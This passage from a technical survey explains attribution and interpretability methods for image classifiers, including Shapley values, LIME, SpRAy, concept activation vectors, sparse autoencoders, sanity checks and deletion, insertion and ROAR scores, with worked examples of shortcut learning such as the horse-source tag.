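The change is large enough to suggest that the maps helped. But no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, and being asked the same questions twice may have made some students more suspicious. The task was also very easy. The cue was a large patch of snow that people recognise immediately, both errors were consistent with it, and nearly half the students had named it without help. The result is therefore weak evidence that LIME would reveal a subtle cue in a classifier that nobody had tampered with.

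### Shapley values and what it means to remove a region

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. For a picture, the players are pixels or regions. Imagine revealing the regions one at a time in a random order and noting how much the output changes when region $i$ appears. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. With $n$ regions, and $v(S)$ for the output when only the regions in $S$ are present,

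$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(S_i\cup\{i\})-v(S_i)\big]$$

where $S_i$ contains the regions that came before $i$ in that order. The values add up to the difference between the output for the full picture and the output with every region absent, so Shapley values have the completeness property too. In the example with the wolf, the snow adds 70 points whether it comes first or second, and the animal adds 10. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values all agree here because the two effects simply add up.

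The exact calculation soon becomes impossible. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the pixels of a 100 by 100 image can be ordered in 10,000 factorial ways, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. People therefore use larger regions instead of single pixels, and a random sample of orders.

A less obvious difficulty is defining "absent". Sarpong and Commey list three common ways to fill in the missing regions: with a fixed baseline, with values drawn at random from other pictures, or with values drawn only from pictures that match the visible part. The last two give the same result only when the features are statistically independent, which parts of a photograph almost never are.

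The choice can determine whether a feature the classifier ignores gets any credit. Suppose half of all pictures show wolves, always on snow, and the other half show huskies, never on snow. A classifier outputs 1 for snow and 0 otherwise, and we want to explain its output of 1 for a wolf on snow. With nothing visible, the average output is 0.5.

If we replace missing parts at random, revealing the animal leaves the average output at 0.5 and revealing the snow raises it to 1, so the snow gets 0.5 and the animal gets 0. If we replace them using only pictures that match the revealed part, revealing the wolf also raises the average to 1, because every picture with a wolf has snow. Whichever part is revealed first then gets the full 0.5, and averaging over the two orders gives the snow and the animal 0.25 each. By the definition of reliance used here, the first answer is right about the classifier,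 since changing the animal never changes its output. The second answer also reflects how often wolves and snow occur together in the data.

### Why the same image gets different maps

When the effects of regions don't add up, the methods disagree even when each is calculated correctly. Let $x_1$ be the strength of the mane in a picture and $x_2$ the strength of the legs. One classifier requires both features and computes $\min(x_1,x_2)$. Another requires only one and computes $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$. Both output 1 for the pictures below, and absent features have strength 0. Sundararajan and colleagues use the first function, at the same point, to contrast integrated gradients with Shapley values. Each pair in the table gives the mane's score, then the legs' score.

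| Method | What it measures | Needs both, at (1, 3) | Accepts either, at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a slight change | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Contribution along a gradual change from the baseline | 1, 0 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| Occlusion | Effect of removing one feature | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley values | Average effect of adding a feature in random order | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
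| LIME, all copies weighted equally | Best weighted sum over altered copies | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

For the classifier that needs both features, the gradient is zero for the legs because they are stronger than necessary and only the mane limits the score. Occlusion gives each feature the full score, since removing either one reduces the output to 0. For the classifier that accepts either feature, the gradient and occlusion are both zero everywhere, although the label depends entirely on these two features. Shapley values give each feature one half in both cases, so they can't distinguish the two classifiers.

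LIME's scores depend on its settings. If the copies with both features missing have almost no weight, the scores move towards 1 and 1 for the first classifier and 0 and 0 for the second, the same as occlusion. Running LIME on the same picture and network with different values of $\sigma$ can therefore produce maps that lead to different conclusions. The table omits Grad-CAM and LRP because they work through the layers of a particular network.

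Similar disagreements appear with real networks. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Rank correlation is 1 when two methods put the features in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 photographs and found an average correlation of only 0.254. The correlation between occlusion and guided backpropagation, an older gradient method, was even lower, at 0.168.

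Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two maps is correct is usually the wrong question, and that anyone who publishes a map should report the baseline and other choices behind it. That is good advice, but some maps are still better than others. If someone wants to know how covering the legs changes the network's output, running the network on the covered picture gives the right answer.

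### Search-based and transformer methods of 2026

The image versions of the methods above are eight to thirteen years old, apart from refinements, and people still use them widely. Newer work has gone in two main directions. One is search-based methods, which look directly for the regions that produce the label. They use greedy search, which starts from a blank picture, tries each region in turn, keeps the one that helps most, and repeats until every region is ranked. This takes many runs of the classifier because each step tests all the remaining regions again.

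In *PhaseWin*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of runs. Their algorithm tests all the remaining regions once, accepts the best, sets aside those that did much worse, and compares only a small group of promising ones before it tests everything again. They used 5,000 ImageNet pictures that the convolutional network ResNet-101 had labelled correctly, each divided into 50 regions. The insertion score in the table is the average probability of the class as regions are added to a blank picture in ranked order, so higher is better. The deletion score is the average as regions are removed from the full picture in the same order, so lower is better. RISE, an earlier method, averages the results of thousands of random masks.

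| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Runs per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.465 | 0.364 | not given |
| Integrated gradients | 0.506 | 0.335 | not given |
| RISE | 0.608 | 0.243 | 5,000 |
| Greedy search | 0.793 | 0.145 | 1,744 |
| PhaseWin | 0.767 | 0.156 | 908 |

PhaseWin comes close to greedy search with about half the runs. The large gap between these two search methods and the rest is less informative, because the searches choose regions using the same kind of insertion and deletion results that the table reports, while the gradient was not designed to do well on them.

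Adding regions one by one can also miss regions that matter only in combination. For the classifier that needs both the mane and the legs, adding just one of them to a blank picture doesn't raise the score, so a search based only on this score has no basis for choosing either first. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with TRACE, a method that searches for a whole set of regions at once. It draws many random sets of a fixed size, runs the model with only those regions visible, keeps the best sets, and makes their regions more likely to be drawn in the next round.

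Starting greedy search from TRACE's set raised the insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868 for a CLIP vision transformer and from 0.841 to 0.848 for ResNet-101, with fewer runs in both cases. On ResNet-101 the deletion score worsened from 0.130 to 0.142, which may be because TRACE's default setting scores sets only on whether they are sufficient for the label, not on whether they are necessary. The user must also choose the size of the set in advance, and results vary slightly between runs because the sampling is random.

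The second direction adapts heat maps to vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps for Grad-CAM to use. In a transformer, attention weights determine how much information flows from each image patch to the extra token used to predict the label. These weights alone don't measure importance well, since a patch can receive a lot of attention and still count against the class. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) therefore multiplies each patch's attention weight by a gradient-based measure of how much the patch's information raises or lowers the class score, then adds up the results over the last 8 of the network's 12 blocks.

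Su and Luo's method, BiCAM, keeps the negative values that Grad-CAM sets to zero. In a picture of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" is the reverse. Su and Luo caution that a negative score measures the effect of a small change in the network's activations, so removing the zebra wouldn't necessarily raise the score for "tusker".

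They measured faithfulness by removing patches in order of their scores, once from the least important and once from the most important, and taking the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves. On ImageNet the difference was 0.382 for BiCAM and 0.369 for AG-CAM, the best of the earlier methods they tested. They also measured how well the maps overlapped with the outlines of objects, dividing the area that a map and an object share by the total area they cover. On VOC, where many pictures contain several objects, the positive part of the map had an overlap of 0.370 with the object in question, compared with 0.356 for AG-CAM. The negative part overlapped less with the other objects, scoring 0.259 on VOC and 0.114 on COCO, whose pictures are more crowded.

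These advantages are small compared with the effect of BiCAM's settings, which Su and Luo chose using VOC, one of the datasets in the comparison. One setting, the temperature, controls how evenly the method spreads the attention weights over the patches. At a temperature of 2, the overlap on VOC was 0.370. It fell to 0.105 at a temperature of 1 and to 0.206 at 3, although the classifier and its labels stayed the same.

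## Explanations from concepts, training images, altered images and internal features

A heat map shows which places in a picture affected the output, but not which property of those places mattered. If the map for a zebra highlights its flank, the network may be relying on the stripes, the lack of colour or the curve of the belly. A heat map also covers only one picture. If a shortcut appears in a fifth of the pictures of a class, someone who inspects five maps at random has a 33% chance of missing it ($0.8^5$). To fill these gaps, researchers compare many heat maps at once, test for concepts that a person has named, trace labels back to training pictures, alter pictures until the label changes, and split a network's activations into separate features.

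### The horse tag and spectral relevance analysis

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) sorts the heat maps for a whole class into groups, so a person has to look at only a few maps from each group. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced it in the same paper that described the horse tag. Their pictures came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object.

The classifier that relied on the tag was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that isn't a neural network. It summarises small grey-scale patterns in the whole picture and in seven parts of it, such as strips and quarters, then computes a weighted sum of the results. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared it with a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, using average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with the object above pictures without it. For horses, the Fisher vector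 classifier scored 80.5% and the network 81.6%. Neither was as close to perfect as some retellings suggest, and nobody could have told from these scores that the two worked differently.

Heat maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but many of those for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse. The heat maps had suggested what to edit, and the edits directly tested reliance on the tag.

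Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The Fisher vector classifier has separate weights for each part of the picture, so it can easily learn that one corner predicts the label. The network already had features for recognising animals, because ImageNet's classes include zebras and sorrel horses.

They found the tag by looking at individual maps, which is slow, and then used SpRAy to automate part of the search:

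1. Make a heat map for every picture of the class.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size and measure how similar each pair is.
3. Estimate the number of groups from the similarities, and assign each map to a group.
4. Have a person look at examples from each group and judge whether the classifier is relying on something acceptable.

The third step uses the eigenvalues of a matrix. Suppose there are four maps, two that highlight a corner and two that highlight the centre. The similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.1 between maps from different pairs. Let $W$ be the table of similarities, with zeros on its diagonal, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of its row sums, which are all 1.2. The eigenvalues of $D-W$ are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. The number of small eigenvalues before the big jump gives the number of groups. Here the jump is from 0.4 to 2.2, so there are two groups.

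SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps. One highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other parts of a riding competition, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The tag formed two groups because SpRAy compares the positions of highlighted areas. Hinns and Martens (2025) point out in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that SpRAy would probably scatter a watermark over many groups if its position varied.

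The method also uncovered a shortcut in the neural network. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had padded rectangular ones by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes this usually produced a band of plain blue, which the network used as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed the shortcut when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye.

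With SpRAy, a person still has to work out what each group has in common. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) found that this took considerable manual work on a dataset as large as ImageNet, and they extended the method to automate more of it.

### Tables of named segments

Hinns and Martens avoid the problem of position by averaging heat maps over named parts of the picture. A separate program, called a segmentation model, marks which pixels belong to the eyes, the mane, the watermark and so on. If $A_{xy}$ is the heat map's score at a pixel and segment $i$ contains $Z_i$ pixels, the segment's score is

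$$\bar a_i=\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{(x,y)\in i}A_{xy}$$

A segment attribution table lists the parts of a picture that heat maps score highest for a class as a whole. It is made by dropping the sign of the heat-map scores, ranking the segments within each picture and averaging over many pictures.

Ranking segments by their average score per pixel favours small, concentrated ones. If the scores in a 500-pixel watermark add up to 5 and those in a 20,000-pixel body add up to 40, the watermark's average is 0.01 and the body's is 0.002. The watermark ranks first, although the body contributed eight times as much in total.

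To test the tables, Hinns and Martens trained networks to tell horses from zebras. They put watermarks in random corners of some of the zebra training pictures, varying the share between networks, and then computed the tables on test pictures that all had watermarks. Once 15% of the zebra training pictures had a watermark, its influence was clearly visible in the table. It became clear from accuracy only at higher shares. At 25%, accuracy on watermarked and clean test pictures still differed by only 3.6 percentage points. In the most extreme case the gap was 50 points, because the network classified every picture without a watermark as a horse.

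All the networks received the same test pictures, so the watermark's brightness or contrast cannot explain why it ranked higher when it was more common in the training data. But the segmentation model looked for watermarks because Hinns and Martens had replaced "neck" with "watermark" in its list of 12 parts. Someone who didn't suspect a watermark could let the model choose the parts itself, but it might then miss a faint one.

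### Concept activation vectors

Stripes, age and sepia tones have no fixed place in a picture, so a table of segments can't list them. Been Kim and co-workers proposed concept activation vectors for such properties in 2018. Anders and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Collect one set of pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and another set that don't.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
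3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its weights form a vector $v$ that points from "not striped" towards "striped".
4. For a picture with activations $h$ in that layer, calculate how fast the class score changes when $h$ moves a little in the direction of $v$.

The last step is a directional derivative:

$$\nabla_h s_c(h)\cdot v=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{s_c(h+\epsilon v)-s_c(h)}{\epsilon}$$

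Suppose the layer has two activations, the gradient of the zebra score is (2, −1) and $v$ is (0.6, 0.8). The derivative along $v$ is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. Researchers usually report the share of a class's pictures with a positive derivative.

The linear classifier in step 3 is a probe, which by itself shows only that the stripes are decodable. The derivative helps show whether the class score responds to them. But it has the usual limits of gradients, and can be zero when the concept is present more strongly than necessary.

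The vector can also point in a misleading direction, for the same reason that a good classifier can rely on a suppressor. Suppose one activation is $a_1=z+\eta$, where $z$ is 1 for striped pictures and −1 for others, and a second activation $a_2=\eta$ contains only the noise. The best boundary uses $a_1-a_2$, so $v$ is (1, −1). Now take a class score equal to $-a_2$. Its derivative along $v$ is 1, so stripes appear to raise the score. But adding stripes to a picture changes only $a_1$, which doesn't affect the score.

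The most practical limit is that someone has to think of the concept before testing it. No one would have collected pictures with and without a band of repeated border pixels before learning that the network used it. Anders and colleagues therefore first search for suspicious groups of heat maps with SpRAy, then train a concept activation vector on the pictures in one such group to check how sensitive the network is to what those pictures share.

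### Tracing a label to the training pictures

A network learns its shortcuts from its training images, so another approach is to identify which of those images affected a particular output. The direct way is to remove one image, retrain the network and compare the outputs, but doing this for thousands of images would take far too long.

Influence functions estimate the result from gradients. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on training picture $i$ with respect to the network's weights, and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss on the test picture. The estimated effect on the test loss of giving picture $i$ slightly more weight in training is

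$$I(i,t)=-g_t^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$$

where $H$ is a matrix describing how the gradients themselves change as the weights change. For a large network, $H$ is expensive to work with. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, also found that influence functions often picked out odd or mislabelled training pictures, a known weakness of the method.

They preferred a simpler score. A small training step that lowers the loss on picture $i$ moves the weights in the direction $-g_i$. This also lowers the test loss if $g_t$ points in a similar direction to $g_i$, and raises it if $g_t$ points the opposite way. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

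$$S(i,t)=\frac{g_t\cdot g_i}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_i\rVert}$$

For example, if $g_t$ is (3, 4), a training picture with gradient (4, 3) scores 24/25 = 0.96 and is helpful. One with gradient (−4, 3) scores 0, and one with gradient (−3, −4) scores −1 and is harmful. Bacha and George then differentiate the score with respect to the pixels of the training picture. This gives a heat map showing which parts of the training picture affect its influence on the test picture.

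Such a map can reveal a shortcut that is missing from the test picture. Bacha and George put a red square in the bottom right corner of training pictures of sheep and left the pictures of cows alone. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures learned to use the square, and it often labelled sheep without one as cows. For a misclassified sheep with no square, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. The most influential training pictures were sheep with red squares, and the maps on those pictures highlighted the square.

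In the sense used here, the network relied on the red square even in pictures without it, because adding it would have changed the label. Covering parts of the test picture would not have revealed this either. To discover it, someone would have had to think of adding a red square or look at the training pictures.

In a further test on three CIFAR-10 classes, Bacha and George varied the share of dog pictures with a coloured patch and trained a new network each time. As the share rose, the networks misclassified more ships with a patch as dogs, and more of the highest-scoring pixels in the training-side maps fell inside the patch. The maps therefore reflected how much the networks relied on the patch, at least when it was conspicuous and in a fixed place.

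They also checked individual maps by masking training pictures. When they kept the 20% of pixels with the highest scores and trained for one more step on the masked picture, the test loss fell by 0.078 on average, whereas it rose by 0.083 with a random 20%. The advantage was statistically clear when they kept between 10% and 60% of the pixels. But these gradients are suited to predicting the effect of a single extra step, so the check doesn't show that the same pixels were important throughout the original training.

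### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is an altered version of a picture that gets a different label and differs from the original as little as possible. If $d$ measures the difference between two pictures, finding one means solving

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')\quad\text{such that}\quad \text{label}(x')\neq\text{label}(x)$$

In the earlier example of a wolf on snow, covering the snow changed the label and covering the animal did not. If those are the only permitted changes, the counterfactual is the picture with the snow covered. Unlike most heat maps, this explanation has already been tested, because someone has run the classifier on the altered picture and seen the label change.

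A small difference is harder to define for pixels. If $d$ only adds up changes in brightness, the nearest picture with another label usually looks identical to the original, and the change is an adversarial perturbation that people can't interpret. Researchers therefore restrict the search to realistic pictures, often with a generative model, a network trained to produce images. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* describes how researchers have used such models to change a patient's apparent demographic group in brain scans.

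A generative model can change more of an image than intended. If all its training pictures of wolves had snow, it may also remove the snow when it turns a wolf into a husky. If the classifier's label then changes, nobody can tell from the new picture whether the animal or the snow was responsible.

Editing one named part at a time avoids this. In earlier work, Hinns and Martens altered segments of many pictures and counted how often altering each kind of segment changed the label. They note that the method gives no explanation for a picture when none of the edits it tries changes the label, and that it has to run the classifier again for every edit. They add that simple edits such as blurring often work poorly on large modern networks. Researchers also use counterfactual images as extra training pictures to repair a classifier.

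### Splitting activations into features

The methods above need a person to name a concept, choose an edit or interpret a group of maps. Sparse autoencoders search for features inside the network without named concepts. They address superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A single activation then responds to several unrelated things, so looking at activations one by one helps little.

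Suppose a layer has two activations and stores three features, "stripes", "wheels" and "water", as three directions at equal angles:

$$d_1=(1,\,0),\quad d_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\quad d_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

The first activation changes with all three features. If a picture contains only wheels, at strength 1, the layer's output is (−0.5, 0.87). Many other combinations of strengths would produce the same output, because the three directions add up to zero. For example, strengths of 1, 2 and 1 produce the same output as 0, 1 and 0. Training a sparse autoencoder favors 0, 1 and 0 because those strengths add up to 1 rather than 4.

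The autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations $h$ of the one under study. Its encoder turns $h$ into a longer list of feature strengths $z$, and its decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from them:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of the strengths:

$$\text{loss}=\lVert\hat h-h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k|z_k|$$

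The penalty keeps most strengths at or near zero for any one picture. People then name a feature by looking at the pictures in which it is strongest. They can also switch the feature off by setting its strength to zero, decoding the strengths and running the rest of the original network on the output.

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with a ConvNeXt network that sorted photographs of aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. The last stage of the network produces 768 activations at each of 49 positions, and the autoencoder split them into 8,192 features. Sharma picked eight that seemed easy to interpret, including landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. None matched its concept exactly. For example, the landing gear feature sometimes responded to engines, and its 50 strongest examples all came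 from the Boeing 737.

For each feature, Sharma took those 50 examples and either blurred the picture in a 3-by-3 block of positions where the feature was strongest or switched the feature off inside the network. The table gives averages over the eight features.

| Change | Fall in the correct class's score | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the region around the feature | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random region | 1.074 | 4.5% |
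| Switch off the feature where it is strongest | 0.007 | 0% |
| Switch off the feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
| Switch off a random feature everywhere | 0.000 | 0% |

The first two rows suggest that the features mark regions the network depends on, though a random region is more likely to contain sky. Blurring a region weakens everything in it, so the 22% doesn't measure reliance on the landing gear or the windows alone. Switching off a feature is a more specific change, and it had almost no effect. Sharma attributes this to the evidence for an aircraft type being spread over many features and places. If so, individual features are not separate causes of the label, and researchers would have to switch off groups of them to find out what the label depends on.

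Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, got much larger effects by switching off groups of features. They used a small set of pictures labelled for whether a shortcut was present to find the 1% of autoencoder features whose strengths correlated most with the shortcut's presence, then switched these off without retraining the classifier. In one task, classifying skin lesions, half of the benign cases and almost none of the malignant ones had coloured bandages in the picture. With 25 labelled pictures per group, a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy rose from 33.5% to 74.9%. On Waterbirds it rose from 67.9% to 83.3%.

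The gains varied with the network. For AlexNet on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.2% to 41.2%, but retraining only the final layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues had done, raised it to 58.4%. The autoencoder method also requires someone to know the shortcut and label examples of it, so here the autoencoder only helps remove shortcuts that are already known.

### Doubts about what the features mean

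Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most, which can mislead in the same way as a heat map. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, show pairs of features that respond to the same regions of nearly the same pictures. In one pair, one feature encodes whether a pattern is present and the other encodes how dense it is.

To tell them apart, they change the strength of one feature and turn the result back into a picture. If $z_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ at some position and $w_k$ is its direction in the decoder, the altered activations are

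$$h'=h+(\gamma-1)\,z_k\,w_k$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 1 changes nothing, setting it to 0 removes the feature, and values above 1 strengthen it. A separate network, trained to reconstruct images from such activations, then produces the altered image. In one example, the images that activated a feature most strongly showed birds with pale tail feathers, but many of the birds were also in flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail white, so tail colour described the feature better than flight did.

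Gu and colleagues tested explanations of a feature by giving them to GPT-5.6 Terra, a vision-language model, and asking it which of two new pictures would activate the feature more. For features of the vision transformer DINOv3 on a set of bird photographs, the model answered correctly 62.8% of the time with a written description, 73.0% with examples of pictures with high and low activation, and 74.8% when the altered images were added to those examples. Adding altered images improved accuracy in seven of eight such comparisons, by up to two percentage points.

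Control over the features was also inexact. Intervening on a feature of individual image patches moved that feature in the intended direction in 64.4% of cases. Intervening on features of the whole image, through groups of patch features, did so in 87.0% of cases. The experiments concern what a feature encodes, so they don't establish whether any class label depends on it.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) question whether researchers can tell an interpretable autoencoder from an uninterpretable one at all. That hypothesis holds that networks represent human-understandable concepts as directions in their activations. The loss above rewards accurate rebuilding and small strengths, and neither guarantees that a feature matches a human concept.

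One automated score for image features is adapted from research on language models. A captioning model describes each square of a 4-by-4 grid over each picture. A language model uses the captions and the feature's strengths for five pictures to guess what the feature responds to, then predicts the strengths in ten other pictures from that guess. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. In a small study with 16 people, the language model's scores and the people's scores correlated at 0.62. The study covered only two features and 14 usable pictures, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.13 and 0.87.

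Chiaburu and colleagues then compared 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision network and dataset. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations well, accounting for 89% to 99% of their variance, but the average interpretability scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. These scores did not correlate strongly with any standard measure, including one designed to test whether a feature responds to a single concept. The captions may be part of the reason, because they discard visual detail and often use generic words. A low score can therefore mean that the feature is hard to interpret or that the captioning model failed to describe it.

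## What makes an explanation faithful to the model

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes, and plausible if it looks right to people. A heat map or a named feature can be plausible without being faithful at all.

A program could make heat maps for a dog classifier without ever running the classifier. It could run only an edge detector, a fixed filter that responds wherever brightness changes sharply. Given a photograph of a dog on a lawn, it would draw a neat outline of the dog, with bright spots at the eyes and nose. It would draw the same outline for a classifier that relies on the grass, or for one with random weights, so the outline is not evidence that the classifier recognises dogs by their shape, though many people would read it that way. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the output of an edge detector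 with real heat maps for an ImageNet network and found some of them strikingly similar.

A faithful explanation can also look like nonsense. Carter and colleagues, who found that networks can be confident on a few scattered pixels, point out that a network might rely only on such patterns. A faithful explanation of that network would have to show the scattered pixels. Their experiments don't show that ordinary networks work this way, but the networks they trained on only 5% of the pixels do, since they had no other pixels to learn from.

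How neat a map looks is only weak evidence of whether the method is faithful, because a messy map could come from the method or from the network. Carter and colleagues warn that methods designed to match human expectations may mislead people into thinking that a network works as intended. To check faithfulness, researchers have to change the network or the image and see whether the explanation changes accordingly.

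### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test changes the network:

1. Make a heat map for a picture using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, make another map, and continue until no trained weights are left.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

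A variant of the test randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others alone. Either way, if the map stays the same when the learned weights are gone, it can't depend on what the network learned.

They ran the test on the ImageNet network Inception v3, in 17 stages. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation, which works like the gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU step on the way back to the pixels, failed because its map stayed almost the same at every stage. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by Grad-CAM's, also failed.

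The result for integrated gradients depended on the comparison used. In a picture of a bird, the outline was still visible after several stages, and the sizes of the scores stayed correlated with the original ones, but their signs became unrelated almost immediately. The outline survives because the method multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by that pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, a white digit on black gets a digit-shaped map even from a random network.

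Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels. These networks could not have learned what distinguishes one digit from another, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the randomisation test the bare minimum an explanation method must satisfy, but a method can easily pass it for the wrong reason. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that maps of unrelated random noise get close to the best possible score on a common similarity measure. A program that drew fresh noise for every picture would therefore pass, even though, like the edge detector, it ignores the network completely. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain their good results.

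Binder and colleagues also found that randomising the upper layers preserves some of the network's behaviour. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, nothing above them can, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, its class scores stayed clearly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should therefore stay similar too, which would lower its score on the test.

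Binder and colleagues changed the picture instead. They replaced the 30 regions of each picture that a method scored highest with blurred copies and measured how far the network's output fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation found more influential regions than the gradient or integrated gradients did. Binder and colleagues accept the randomisation test as a pass-or-fail check but reject it as a way to rank the methods that pass.

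Whether a method fails a sanity check can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) ran the test on pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version. It highlighted the relevant object for trained networks and produced visibly different maps for random ones. In an ordinary photograph with one main object, a good map and an edge detector may both outline that object, so the original test can't easily distinguish them.

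### Deletion and insertion scores

The usual way to test a map by changing the picture is to compute the deletion and insertion scores, used earlier to compare search-based methods. *RISE* (2018) introduced both. For a picture whose $N$ pixels a map has ranked, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write them as

$$\text{del}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_c\big(x\text{ without its top }k\text{ pixels}\big),\qquad \text{ins}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_c\big(\text{only the top }k\text{ pixels of }x\big)$$

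Suppose a picture of a horse has four regions and the network gives "horse" a probability of 90%. Map 1 ranks the regions head, legs, grass, sky, and map 2 ranks them in the reverse order. The table shows the probability of "horse" after each step.

| | 1 region | 2 regions | 3 regions | 4 regions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1, removing | 50% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 17.5% |
| Map 1, adding | 60% | 85% | 90% | 90% | 81.25% |
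| Map 2, removing | 90% | 85% | 60% | 5% | 60% |
| Map 2, adding | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 38.75% |

Map 1 does better on both measures, with a lower deletion score and a higher insertion score. Both scores depend only on how a map orders the regions, so a map that gives the head 99 times the weight of the legs scores the same as one that weights them almost equally, as long as the order is the same.

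Deletion and insertion scores don't always favour the same map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) notes that deletion starts from the real picture and insertion from a blank one. A map that sharply picks out a few small regions tends to do well on deletion, while a more spread-out map does better on insertion because it adds secondary evidence sooner.

Researchers can also train a method directly on the scores. Schinagl and colleagues trained a separate network, AHA, to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores for a vision transformer. On 50,000 ImageNet pictures, it scored 0.138 for deletion and 0.611 for insertion, compared with 0.186 and 0.554 for integrated gradients and 0.286 and 0.498 for Grad-CAM. They recognised that such a network could learn to exploit pixel patterns that disrupt the classifier, so they ranked whole regions during training and penalised isolated high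 scores. These precautions push the maps towards compact, object-shaped areas, which would make them more plausible but less faithful if the classifier relies on scattered pixels.

### Masked pictures and retraining

The deletion score has a more basic problem. A photograph with half its pixels greyed out is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail on it whichever pixels are missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures masked in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information about the class was still there, but the original network could not use it.

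Their solution is a test named ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They mask the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test picture, train a network from scratch on the masked pictures, and measure its accuracy. A better map should make accuracy fall further. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better on this test than choosing pixels at random. Two other methods did much better. Both combine maps from 15 noisy copies of each picture, one by averaging the squared scores and the other by taking their variance.

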